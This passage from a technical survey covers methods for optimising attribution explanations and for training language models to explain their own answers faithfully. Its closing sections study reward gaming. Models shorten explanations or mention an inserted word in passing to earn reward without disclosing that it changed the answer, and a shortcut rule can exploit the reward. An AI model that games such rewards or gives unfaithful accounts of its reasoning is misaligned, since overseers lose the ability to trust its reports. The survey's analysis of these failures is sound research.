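The largest models in this experiment were BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base, which have little more than 100 million parameters. The RoBERTa test included only LIME, Random Search and Parallel Local Search, and Parallel Local Search did best there too. A larger model makes each pass slower but doesn't add words to the input, so the number of sets to search stays the same. However, a larger model's output may respond to masks either more smoothly or less smoothly, and these results can't show which.

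Gradient Search may do relatively better on longer inputs. Random Search beat it on comprehensiveness by 34 points on SNLI and 26 on BoolQ, but by only 11 to 15 on the three datasets with the longest texts. This is weak evidence for a trend, because there are only five datasets and they differ in many other ways. Parallel Local Search still led by at least 18 points on all five.

Images suit gradient methods better than text does, because a partly blurred image is still a fairly natural input. Neighbouring pixels also usually belong together, so requiring a smooth mask loses little. In 2019, Fong and colleagues compared their extremal masks with RISE, which uses only the model's outputs, by checking whether the highest point of each explanation fell on the object. On the VOC photographs with the VGG16 classifier, it did so in 88.0% of cases for extremal masks and 86.9% for RISE. This test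 measures how well an explanation locates the object, not how faithful it is to the model.

A good mask can also rank pixels poorly. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, ranked pixels by the weights in Fong and Vedaldi's original masks. On ImageNet, the masks scored 136 on insertion, compared with 32 for a random ranking. But on deletion, where lower is better, they scored 615, compared with 315 for the random ranking. One likely reason is that Hsieh and colleagues replaced pixels with random values. A random ranking scatters this noise across the whole photograph, which spoils it quickly, while the mask concentrates the noise in one area.

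Their own method combines search with gradients. It scores a set of pixels by the smallest change to those pixels that alters the prediction, uses gradients to find that change, and builds up the set greedily. On ImageNet, its insertion score of 184 was the best of the methods they compared, but SHAP did better on deletion, scoring 143 against the method's 220.

Other work narrows the gap by filtering the gradients. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) removes the fine-grained, high-frequency part of a gradient, choosing the cut-off for each model and explainer to maximise faithfulness scores. Tuning this one number makes gradient-based attributions rival those from black-box methods.

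In a 2026 experiment, Gu and colleagues' search method was better at finding image regions that restore a correct answer than IGOS++, which optimises a mask with integrated gradients. The test measured whether regions were sufficient for the right answer, so it doesn't show which approach would do better on comprehensiveness.

### Choosing a method

The level of access to the model rules out some methods, and the choice among the rest often depends on the number of features ($L$ in the table).

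| Method | Access | Number of features | Type of metric | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam or greedy search | Outputs | Dozens to a few hundred | Rankings with useful partial scores | About $L^2$ passes at width 1 | Misses features that matter only in combination |
| Parallel Local Search | Outputs | Tested on texts averaging up to about 480 words | Any score for a set of fixed size | Fixed in advance, such as 1,000 passes per size | Stalls when swaps stop helping |
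| Continuous mask | Gradients | Hundreds of weights or more | Smooth score for one mask | 300 to 1,600 steps per mask | Depends on half-strength inputs |
| Gumbel-Softmax mask | Gradients | Tested on texts averaging up to about 480 words | Differentiable score for a discrete set | At least two passes per step | Noisy or vanishing gradients |
| Likelihood-ratio estimate | Outputs | Few, unless many passes are affordable | Any numerical score | Grows with the number of features | High variance |
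| FreeMCG | Scores for all classes, plus a diffusion model | Whole images | Optimises no removal metric directly | One pass through each model per generated image | Credits pixels that merely vary together |

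## Training a network to produce attributions

Search and gradient optimisation start from scratch for every input. If one explanation takes 10 seconds, a million take almost four months on a single machine. A trained explainer is a network that does most of this computation in advance, during training, so each new attribution takes only one pass through the network, often within milliseconds. Researchers call this amortised explanation because it spreads the computation used for training over all the explanations that follow.

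### Copying an explainer or optimising a metric

One way to train the network is to run an existing explainer, such as SHAP, on thousands of inputs and teach the network to reproduce the resulting attributions. This takes a lot of computation before training starts, and the network learns to reproduce the explainer's errors too. The other way is to score the network's own attributions on a faithfulness metric and adjust its weights to improve the score, which requires no examples of good explanations.

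*FastSHAP* (2021) lies between the two. It aims at SHAP's values but doesn't need them for training, because they are also the solution to a least-squares problem. In the form that *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives, with outputs measured relative to the empty input, the attributions $\phi_i(x)$ should minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\left(f(S)-f(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $S$ is a random subset of the features, drawn with SHAP's weighting of subsets. During training, FastSHAP samples subsets, runs the target model on them and adjusts the network so that its values add up to the outputs. Like infidelity, this loss measures how well sums of attributions predict the model's behaviour. FastSHAP therefore optimises a metric, but one whose best explanation is already known.

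### Making a ranking differentiable

Deletion and insertion have no such known optimum for a deep network. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) introduces Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), which trains an explainer for image classifiers directly on these two scores.

The deletion score is hard to optimise by gradient descent because computing it requires sorting the words by their attribution scores. Suppose an explainer scores the words of the film review 3 for "great", 2 for "superb" and 1 for "slow". Raising the score of "great" to 3.1 leaves the order unchanged, so the deletion score stays at 0.433 and its derivative is zero. The deletion score changes only when two words swap places. If "superb" overtakes "great", the deletion score jumps to 0.467, and the derivative is undefined at the jump.

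AHA replaces the sorted order with a table that records the degree to which each feature belongs at each position. For $N$ features with scores $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the procedure is as follows.

1. Give each place in the ranking a target value, from $p_1 = 1$ for the first place down to $p_N = 1/N$ for the last.
2. Measure how well each score matches each place with $L_{ij} = -(a_i - p_j)^2$.
3. Add random noise from the Gumbel distribution to every entry, so that training explores different orders, and divide by a temperature $\tau$.
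4. Take the exponential of every entry, which makes them all positive.
5. Divide each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeat 30 times. This is the Sinkhorn algorithm. By the end, every row and every column adds up to approximately 1.
6. Add up the first $k$ columns. The result is a soft mask that shows how far each feature belongs to the top $k$.

With a temperature of 1 and no noise, the film review gives the following values.

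| Word | First place | Second place | Third place | Top-2 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| "superb" | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| "slow" | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Before the normalisation, "slow" matches the first place best because its score and the target value are both 1. The normalisation corrects this by making the words' shares of each place add up to one. The masks now change smoothly with the scores, so the derivatives exist.

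The negated square expands into three terms, $-a_i^2$, $2a_ip_j$ and $-p_j^2$. The first is constant along each row and the last along each column, so the normalisation removes both and the table depends only on $2a_ip_j/\tau$. Multiplying all three scores by ten raises the share of "great" in first place from 0.54 to 0.97. A network can therefore sharpen its masks by spreading out its scores, which may be why changing the temperature between 0.5 and 2 made little difference in Schinagl and colleagues' tests.

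They argue that this also favours compact attributions. Completely removing the few decisive regions makes the model's confidence drop early, whereas masking every region at one-third strength does not. But if the network spreads out its scores to sharpen the masks, the gaps between scores don't directly measure the regions' effects.

The soft masks blend the image with a reference image, such as plain grey, and the target model processes the results. The training loss is the soft deletion score minus the soft insertion score,

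$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{Del}^{\mathrm{soft}}-\mathrm{Ins}^{\mathrm{soft}},$$

and its derivatives pass back through the target model and the masks to the explainer. The target model itself does not change. The explainer is a large pretrained vision network, also left unchanged, with a trainable part on top that turns its features into a score for each pixel. It receives the class as a second input, so it can produce different attributions for "dog" and "cat" on the same photograph. Training still relies on partly removed regions, which have the same half-strength problem as continuous masks, but the reported scores come from ordinary deletion and insertion.

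### Guarding against pixel-level shortcuts

An explainer trained on single pixels could, like an unrestricted mask, lower the deletion score through sharp patterns that cause errors in the target model. Ranking single pixels would also be impractical, because the table for a 224 × 224 photograph would have about 2.5 billion entries.

Schinagl and colleagues therefore divide each training image into a grid, average the pixel scores within each square and rank the squares. The number of squares per side varies at random between 7 and 28, and the grid shifts by a random amount, so the explainer can't adapt to one set of boundaries. They evaluate the curve at 16 evenly spaced steps instead of removing the squares one by one. They also discourage isolated peaks with a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the attribution and a smoothed copy of it.

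The grid size has a small effect. On correctly classified images, insertion minus deletion was 0.671 with a fixed grid of 7 × 7 squares, 0.710 with 28 × 28 and 0.715 with random grids. Random grids therefore don't lower this score, but it can't show whether the grids prevent shortcuts, because a successful shortcut would also raise it.

### Results on ImageNet

The next table gives the main results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The scores are for the predicted class, averaged over three reference images (black, grey and blurred). Average drop is the percentage of its confidence that the model loses when every pixel is multiplied by its attribution (scaled between 0 and 1). None of the explainers optimises average drop.

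| Explainer | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop, % (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5 | 0.547 |
| Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA) | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7 | 13.6 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 | 1.17 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 12.5 | 0.86 |

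AHA produces an attribution in one pass, in roughly a thousandth of the time taken by MDA, the greedy search by Walker and colleagues. It matches MDA's insertion score and has a better deletion score. TIS, which runs the transformer on subsets of its input patches and does not optimise deletion or insertion, has a higher insertion score than AHA and a deletion score almost as good. Insertion minus deletion is 0.496 for TIS and 0.473 for AHA.

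AHA overtakes TIS only after three refinement steps. Each step computes the training loss on the image being explained and adjusts the explainer's weights for that image alone. Refinement is again gradient optimisation per input, starting from the trained explainer, and it takes more than 30 times as long as a single pass.

MDA does poorly on average drop because it gives high values to a few patches and low values to the rest, so multiplying the image by its attribution darkens most of the picture. TIS does best on this measure, although it was not designed for any of the three measures.

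Schinagl and colleagues ran this comparison themselves. They then repeated it under Walker and colleagues' conditions, with 5,000 images that the model classifies confidently, a black reference for deletion and a blur adapted to each image for insertion. AHA scored 0.716 on insertion minus deletion, compared with the 0.624 for MDA and 0.565 for TIS that Walker and colleagues reported. MDA scores higher than TIS under these conditions, which its designers chose, but lower in the first comparison.

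AHA scored 0.555 and TIS 0.543 on the same 5,000 images under ROAD, a held-out metric that fills in removed regions from their surroundings and adds some noise. AHA's lead over TIS thus shrank from 0.151 to 0.012. The two gaps are not strictly comparable because ROAD has a different scale, but the result suggests that much of AHA's advantage is specific to the scores it trains on. MDA scored 0.498 on ROAD and stayed slightly ahead of AHA, by 0.497 to 0.471, on a metric that takes the size of the attributions into account.

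### Learning from outputs alone

AHA needs derivatives from the target model. *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) describes FEX, a method whose trained explainer needs only the model's outputs. The published version appeared at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in 2025.

FEX treats explanation as reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The explainer gives every image patch or word a probability of being kept. It then draws a random mask $m$ from these probabilities, and the target model processes the masked input. The reward is

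$$c(m,x)=\frac{f(m\odot x)}{K_m},$$

where $m\odot x$ is the masked input and $K_m$ is the number of features kept. A high reward means that a few features are enough for a confident prediction. In the film review, "great" alone earns 0.80, "great superb" earns 0.45, and the full review earns 0.27.

The explainer learns through the likelihood-ratio estimate, which Zhang and colleagues applied to single images. Here it adjusts the weights of a network. Leaving out constants, the gradient is

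$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q}\left[\nabla\log q(m\mid x)\,\left(c(m,x)-v(x)\right)\right],$$

where $q$ is the explainer's distribution over masks and $v(x)$ is a second network's prediction of the average reward for the input. Subtracting this prediction lowers the variance. If the average reward for the review is 0.45, a draw of "great" alone has an advantage of 0.35 and becomes more likely, while the full review has a disadvantage of about 0.18 and becomes less likely.

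A second safeguard, borrowed from the proximal policy optimisation algorithm, limits the size of each update. If the limit is 20% and an update doubles the probability of a well-rewarded mask, the objective counts only a 20% increase, so raising the probability further brings no benefit. Pan and colleagues also add a small bonus for varied masks, and a term that ties the explainer's average score for each class to the probability the target model gives that class. Without that term, the explainer couldn't distinguish a golden retriever from a Siamese cat in the same photograph.

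The training objective does not quite match the attribution it is derived from. Pan and colleagues start by scoring each feature with the sum of the rewards of all the masks that contain it. For the review, this gives "great" 1.87, "superb" 1.82 and "slow" 1.12. They then train the explainer to maximise the expected reward, which has a different solution. The expected reward is highest when the explainer always keeps "great" alone or always keeps "superb" alone, so fully optimising it would give one of these words a probability of 1 and the other 0. The extra terms and the limits of a shared network may keep the scores more graded in practice, but the objective favours a minimal sufficient set over a full account of importance.

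FEX was tested on a vision transformer by removing patches from 5,000 ImageNet photographs and averaging the model's accuracy over the whole process. Accuracy should fall quickly when the most important patches are removed first and slowly when the least important are removed first. AttLRP is an explainer that passes relevance backwards through a transformer's attention layers.

| Explainer | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
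|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million training images | 0.322 | 0.730 |
| FEX, 50,000 training images | 0.357 | 0.689 |
| FastSHAP, 50,000 training images | 0.459 | 0.708 |
| AttLRP | 0.365 | 0.709 |
| RISE | 0.504 | 0.723 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.428 | 0.722 |
| Random ranking | 0.635 | 0.579 |

FEX leads on both measures when trained on the full training set. When trained on 50,000 images, it still leads on the first measure but falls behind every method except the random ranking on the second. RISE and integrated gradients were limited to 100 queries per image, fewer than the 500 or more that RISE uses in other comparisons.

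The two tests probably differ in something besides the order of removal, because a random ranking scores 0.635 on one and 0.579 on the other. Reversing a random order gives another random order, so the two scores should be about the same. The gap is large for an average of three runs on 5,000 images.

By default, the explainer has the same architecture as the target model, but someone with access only to the target's outputs might not know that architecture. An explainer with a different architecture, a U-Net, scored 0.335 and 0.713, so FEX can work when the target's architecture is unknown.

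### One objective for ten metrics

AHA and FEX each optimise a particular idea of importance. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to optimise ten faithfulness metrics at once. Four of the metrics compare the summed attributions of a group of features with the effect of removing that group. The other six, which include deletion and insertion, depend only on the ranking of the features.

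Their argument connects the two kinds. Suppose there is an attribution whose sums put every group of features in the right order, so that a group with a larger sum always has a larger effect when removed. The features at the top of the ranking then form the group with the largest sum for their number, so removing them has the largest effect, at every step. The same attribution is therefore optimal for the ranking metrics too. This leads to a single loss,

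$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LC}}=-\,\mathrm{corr}\left(\sum_{i\in I}\phi_i(x),\; f(x)-f(x\setminus I)\right),$$

where $I$ ranges over groups of features, $x\setminus I$ is the input without the group, and the correlation is taken over the groups. The loss varies smoothly with the attributions, so it needs no soft ranking. The removal effects don't depend on the explainer, so it needs no derivatives from the target model either.

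The theorem assumes that such an attribution exists, but often none does. DeepFaith's values lie between 0 and 1, so adding a word to a group can never lower the group's sum. But in the film review, removing "great" and "superb" lowers the probability by 0.60, and removing "slow" as well reduces the drop to 0.30. Signed values would solve the problem in this example, where SHAP's values put all the groups in the right order, but not in general.

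For example, suppose either of two synonyms is enough for most of the model's confidence. Removing one synonym doesn't change the confidence, removing a third word lowers it by 0.1, removing both synonyms lowers it by 0.5, and removing one synonym and the third word lowers it by 0.1. The first two results require the third word to have a higher value than either synonym, but the last two require the second synonym to have a higher value than the third word. No attribution can satisfy both conditions, so the ten metrics have no guaranteed common optimum, and minimising the loss only pushes the network towards the best available correlation.

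Training on this loss alone also worked badly. Guo and colleagues therefore begin by copying existing explainers, after some quality control.

1. Run up to 14 explainers on each training input.
2. Where several attributions are nearly identical, keep one of them.
3. Score the rest on all ten metrics, and discard any attribution that falls in roughly the worst 13 to 22% on even one metric.
4. Train the network to reproduce the remaining attributions.
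5. Gradually shift the weight from copying to the correlation loss.

On ImageNet with the DeiT vision transformer, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.127 with both losses, 0.185 with copying alone and 0.380 with the correlation loss alone. The correlation loss uses ten sampled groups per image, which is very few for 196 patches and may partly explain its poor score when used alone.

The tests cover 12 combinations of dataset and target model, using photographs, eye scans, film reviews, news articles and two tables of numerical data. For each combination, Guo and colleagues ranked the explainers on every metric and averaged the ranks. DeepFaith had the best average rank in all 12, though it tied with occlusion on both news tasks.

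DeepFaith's average rank combines very different results on individual metrics. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, DeepFaith had the best insertion score, 0.577, but integrated gradients had a better deletion score, 0.078 against DeepFaith's 0.106. On film reviews with an LSTM, an older type of text network, integrated gradients scored 0.324 for the correlation between summed attributions and removal effects over random groups of features. DeepFaith scored 0.038, second-worst of nine explainers, although its correlation loss should improve almost exactly this quantity.

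The ten metrics also overlap. Region perturbation is comprehensiveness averaged over inputs, so with the same removal method it gives its best scores to the same rankings as deletion. Two other metrics also remove features from the top of the ranking, so an explainer that does well on this test gets credit four times. Because Guo and colleagues used all ten metrics to select the training examples, none is held out.

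The comparison is also weak because LIME and one version of SHAP received only ten samples per input, too few to reliably estimate values for 196 patches. The appendix to *DeepFaith* prints identical scores in the tables for two tasks, one on eye scans and the other on photographs, so at least one table must be wrong.

### When training pays off

A trained explainer saves time only if people need enough explanations. If training takes $T$ seconds and each explanation then takes $t_{\mathrm{new}}$ seconds instead of $t_{\mathrm{old}}$, the number needed to break even is

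$$n=\frac{T}{t_{\mathrm{old}}-t_{\mathrm{new}}}.$$

Schinagl and colleagues report about 4.5 hours of training for AHA and a break-even point of roughly 1,200 images against MDA. The break-even point is based on elapsed time, but they trained AHA on four graphics cards and timed the explanations on one. Counting the time on every card quadruples the training time. FEX took about 5 hours to train on one card, and Pan and colleagues timed the explanations on the same type of card. The next table applies the formula to both methods.

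| Trained explainer | Explainer it replaces | Seconds saved per image | Images to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | MDA | 13.6 | 4,800 |
| AHA | TIS | 1.15 | 56,000 |
| AHA | ViT-CX | 0.84 | 77,000 |
| FEX | Integrated gradients | 0.305 | 59,000 |
| FEX | RISE | 0.253 | 71,000 |
| FEX | Grad-CAM | 0.008 | 2.3 million |

Grad-CAM takes only 15 milliseconds per image, so it rarely makes sense to replace it for speed. Speed is a better reason to replace MDA, which would take about 190 hours on one card to explain the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. AHA would take 18 card-hours to train and about 13 minutes to explain the same images.

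Guo and colleagues give no training time for DeepFaith, but their other figures provide a lower bound. Nine of the explainers it copies take a total of 0.57 seconds per image, or 3.2 hours for the 20,000 ImageNet photographs in the dataset. If DeepFaith replaces integrated gradients and saves 0.092 seconds per image, it must produce about 124,000 explanations to recover the time spent on this step. Scoring the copied attributions on ten metrics and training the network for 100 rounds take additional time.

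### New images and new models

The three methods make different demands on the user.

| | AHA | FEX | DeepFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the target model in training | Gradients | Outputs | Outputs for the correlation loss, gradients for many of the copied explainers |
| ImageNet data | Full training set, once | Up to 1.3 million images, once | 20,000 images, up to 100 times |
| Training time | 4.5 hours on four cards | 5 hours on one card | Not reported |
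| Time per image | 16 milliseconds | 7 milliseconds | 3 milliseconds |
| After a change to the target model | Refine or retrain | Retrain | Retrain |

All three need training inputs that resemble the ones they will explain. FEX's results drop with 50,000 images, which shows how much this can matter even within ImageNet. Guo and colleagues test DeepFaith on new examples from the datasets it trained on, so their results are little evidence of how it performs on unfamiliar inputs.

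A trained explainer doesn't run the target model when it produces an attribution in a single pass. Guo and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it does save time, but the explanation won't reflect any later changes to the model. Schinagl and colleagues demonstrate this using the AHA explainer. They retrained a classifier on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and its accuracy on such images rose to 100%. AHA, which had been trained on the original classifier, highlighted the usual features of sunglasses in a single pass and missed the circle. Over five refinement steps, which do run the new classifier, the attribution moved towards the circle. The researchers show this in example images but don't report how often it works.

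Schinagl and colleagues also tested an explainer trained for one vision transformer, ViT-B/32, on another, ViT-B/16. Insertion minus deletion fell only from 0.715 to 0.650 without any refinement. They regard this as a strength, and suggest that models that classify an image correctly tend to rely on similar evidence. But it also means that an explainer can score well on a model it wasn't trained on, largely by finding the main object. The score alone can't separate this general skill from knowledge of the particular model, and the two differ in the white circle case.

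## Optimising written explanations from language models

When a language model explains an answer in ordinary sentences, it may give reasons that don't appear in the input. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers "no" and explains that similar poles push each other away. Nobody can test this reason by removing it from the question, because the question doesn't contain it.

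### What replaces removal

Chuang and colleagues contradict the explanation instead. They add the opposite claim to the question and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls:

$$\mathcal{S}=f(X)-f(X\mid\neg E),$$

where $X$ is the question and $\neg E$ is the explanation with its meaning reversed. After reading that similar poles pull each other closer, the model changes its answer to "yes". If the probability of "no" fell from 0.9 to 0.2, the explanation would score 0.7.

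Another approach is to edit the input and check whether the explanation mentions the edit. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) imagine asking a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy, since adding it changed the answer, and not just praise or criticise Jordan's character.

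In a simulatability test, a reader sees the explanation and predicts the model's outputs on new inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) evaluates explanations by whether they let the reader predict the model's behaviour beyond the original input, and whether those predictions are right. For example, a reader given the explanation "Similar poles push each other away" can also predict what the model will say about two negative poles, but not whether it will say copper is magnetic.

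A reader may predict well without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the normalised simulatability gain,

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}},$$

where the two values of $A$ are the reader's accuracy with and without the explanation. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the reader's errors and the gain is 0.25. A misleading explanation gives a negative gain.

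### Searching for a better explanation

FaithLM turns the contradiction test into a search with the following steps.

1. A language model reads the question and the target model's answer, and writes an explanation.
2. A second model, such as GPT-3.5, writes the opposite of the explanation.
3. The target model answers the question again with the opposite claim included, which gives the explanation its score.
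4. The first model reads all the earlier explanations with their scores and writes a new one, aiming for a higher score.
5. The search stops when a contradiction changes the target model's answer, or after a fixed number of rounds.

This search compares complete explanations, as simulated annealing does, but a language model generates the new candidates when given the earlier attempts. The method doesn't change any model's weights, so it can explain a model available only as an online service, provided the service returns probabilities.

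Chuang and colleagues also use the loop to improve the prompt that asks for explanations. They try each prompt on a set of examples, average the scores of the resulting explanations, and have the language model write a better prompt. They can then use the improved prompt on new questions without a separate search for each.

In experiments with four target models and three datasets, the search produced explanations that scored higher than those from baseline methods and matched reference explanations more closely. However, the search optimises the same score used in the comparison, and matching a reference shows that an explanation is correct, not that it is faithful.

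The 2026 version by Chuang and colleagues defines a faithful explanation as one whose contradiction should shift the prediction. But a shift in the prediction doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. Suppose the explanation is "the positive poles of two magnets can't pull each other closer". This only repeats the answer, but contradicting it gives the model the opposite answer, so the explanation could score very well and end the search. A model that treats everything in its prompt as true will also respond to many relevant claims that played no part in its original answer.

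### Training on constructed explanations

A search must be rerun for each question, or at least for each prompt. Another option is to train the target model to write better explanations of itself, but this requires examples of faithful explanations, which nobody has. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) construct approximate examples, which they call pseudo-faithful explanations.

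They use occlusion, replacing each word in turn with a placeholder, to find the word whose loss most lowers the probability of the model's prediction. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, this word might be "hate". They then write the explanation in one of three styles.

- An **attribution** names the word: "hate".
- A **redaction** repeats the sentence with the placeholder in its place.
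- A **counterfactual** replaces it to bring about another prediction: "I love waking up early."

An explanation passes the test if the corresponding edit changes the model's prediction. The score is the share of explanations that pass.

Doi and colleagues used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a Llama 2 model trained to follow instructions. They trained separate models, each on 50,000 constructed explanations mixed with 10,000 of Tulu-2's original training examples so that the models would keep their other skills. The next table shows the scores before and after training on three tasks: the sentiment of short posts, the relation between two sentences, and the topic of news articles.

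| Model and style | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, attribution | 0.120 → 0.300 | 0.199 → 0.457 | 0.248 → 0.199 |
| 7B, redaction | 0.102 → 0.271 | 0.244 → 0.355 | 0.237 → 0.323 |
| 7B, counterfactual | 0.173 → 0.241 | 0.076 → 0.170 | 0.087 → 0.249 |
| 13B, attribution | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| 13B, redaction | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
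| 13B, counterfactual | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Fifteen of the 18 scores rose. Training the models on correct task labels instead left most scores flat or lower, so the gains came from the constructed explanations.

The scores look low partly because often no single word can change the prediction. On 1,000 of the sentiment posts used for training, the constructed attributions changed the 7B model's prediction in 34.2% of cases. Zhou and Shah proved that, with two labels, occlusion's top word changes the decision whenever any single word can. So for about two-thirds of these posts, no one-word attribution could have changed the prediction, and the trained model's score of 0.300 on new posts is close to the limit.

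Doi and colleagues then let the models list any number of words on the sentiment task. Five of the six scores were higher after training, and the score for the 13B model's attributions rose from 0.234 to 0.435. The main tests count only one-word explanations because listing more words makes it easier to change a prediction.

The improvement also carried over between styles. A model that had learned to name the words supporting its prediction got better at reversing the prediction by deleting or replacing those words. This is good evidence that the models learned more than a format, since the styles look different. However, all three styles depend on finding an influential word, and all the training examples come from occlusion. The models may have learned to imitate occlusion, including its failure to account for synonyms, rather than to report how they reach their answers. For one style,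 the gains also appeared on classification tasks the model hadn't trained on.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score explanations, but no examples to copy. The systems below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each prompt, the model writes a group of explanations, and a reward function scores them. The explanation with reward $r_i$ then gets the advantage

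$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes explanations with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of four explanations earns 1 and the rest earn 0, their advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, the group teaches the model nothing. This is the likelihood-ratio method again, with the group average keeping the variance down.

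In *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (ICML 2026), Malladi and Srivastava use GRPO to train OPeX, an 8-billion-parameter explainer that describes the behaviour of a separate target model. The reward combines recoverability, which is how well the explanation reproduces the target model's predictions on examples the explainer has seen, and simulatability, which is how well it predicts them on new inputs.

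Recoverability alone would be easy to satisfy. An explainer for a loan-approval model could list every applicant it had seen, along with the model's decision on each. This list would recover all of those decisions but predict none for new applicants, whereas the rule "approves incomes above 30,000" could do both.

OPeX reaches a recoverability of about 0.99 and a simulatability of about 0.85. It outperforms GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, explainers based on chains of reasoning, and explanations written by people. In user studies, it improved people's classification accuracy by 15% over strong baselines. The user studies are the most informative of these results because people didn't provide the reward. The simulatability score is harder to interpret without a baseline. If the target model gave the same answer to 85% of inputs, a reader could score 0.85 without any explanation by always predicting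 that answer.

OPeX also outperforms *MaNtLE* (2023), an earlier explainer that learned from examples instead of a reward. MaNtLE's explanations rarely contain "and" and never predict "not" a given label, so it does poorly on tasks that need either.

### Rewarding the right mentions

Cheah and colleagues train a model to explain its own decisions, using a reward based on the editing test. Let $I$ be 1 if an edit changes the model's decision, let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the edit, and let each be 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 when $M=I$ and 0 otherwise, so the model should mention an edit exactly when it changes the decision.

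A reward like this can favour a model that never mentions the edits. Suppose 10 of 100 edits change the decision. A model that mentions none of them scores 90%, because it matches on the 90 edits that made no difference. A model that mentions seven of the 10 influential edits, but also 18 of the other 90, scores only 79%.

| Strategy | Influential edits mentioned | Other edits mentioned | Matches | Balanced accuracy |
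|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never mention an edit | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 50% |
| Mention some edits | 7 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 79% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy averages the success rate on influential edits with the success rate on all other edits, so a model that never discloses an edit scores only 50%. The plain reward would train the second model to stop disclosing edits, even though it is the only model that discloses any.

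Cheah and colleagues solve this by balancing the data rather than changing the formula. They keep sampling edits until half of them change the original model's decision, so any fixed strategy scores 0.5 on average. They then report Phi-CCT, the correlation between $I$ and $M$ over the whole dataset.

Balancing the data makes the reward harder to game, but it also makes the scores higher than they would be in ordinary use. The second model in the table has a correlation of 0.35 when only 10 of 100 edits are influential, and only 7 of its 25 mentions are of influential edits. If it behaved the same way on balanced data, its correlation would be 0.50.

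Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on two datasets and kept another two for testing. They used two kinds of edit. One inserts a random word, such as "smilingly". The other suggests an answer that is always wrong, as in "My teacher believes the answer is A". The next table gives the correlation before and after training, with each model tested on the kind of edit it was trained on.

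| Model and edit | New examples, same datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama, suggested answers | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen, suggested answers | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

Training works well on familiar datasets, but only the improvement on suggested answers carries over to new ones. A simple shortcut may explain the difference. The model sees both the suggestion and its own answer before it writes its explanation. If the two match, the suggestion probably changed the answer, so the rule "mention the suggestion when my answer matches it" would earn most of the reward on any dataset. Someone who knew nothing about the model could apply the same rule. Random words don't provide a similar clue about whether they changed the answer.

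Cheah and colleagues highlight one case of transfer between the two kinds of edit, a correlation of 0.178 for Llama. They describe it as the result of training on random words and testing on suggested answers, and take it as a hint that the model learned an abstract rule about disclosure. But their results table lists 0.178 for the opposite direction, training on suggested answers and testing on random words. When Llama was trained on random words, its correlation on suggested answers was 0.057, barely above its original 0.038.

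The reward also counts any appearance of the inserted word as a mention. In one example, the word "tutorially" in an answer option led Llama to choose a different option. After training, its explanation included a passing remark that Remy would not worry about organising directions in a "tutorially" fashion. The explanation earned full reward, though it doesn't disclose that the word changed the answer.

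Cheah and colleagues looked for two other kinds of gaming. Explanations became shorter after training, especially when they didn't mention the edit, and a shorter explanation is less likely to mention the edit wrongly. Copying from the prompt did not increase significantly. The researchers used the original model to label which edits were influential and did not update the labels as training changed the model, so part of the improvement may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final tests use the original model's decisions or the trained model's.

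Models can learn to detect an influence on their decisions without learning to disclose it. Cheah and colleagues trained Qwen to answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a random word had changed its decision, and the correlation between its answers and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552. But models trained this way still failed to mention the influence when they explained their decisions.

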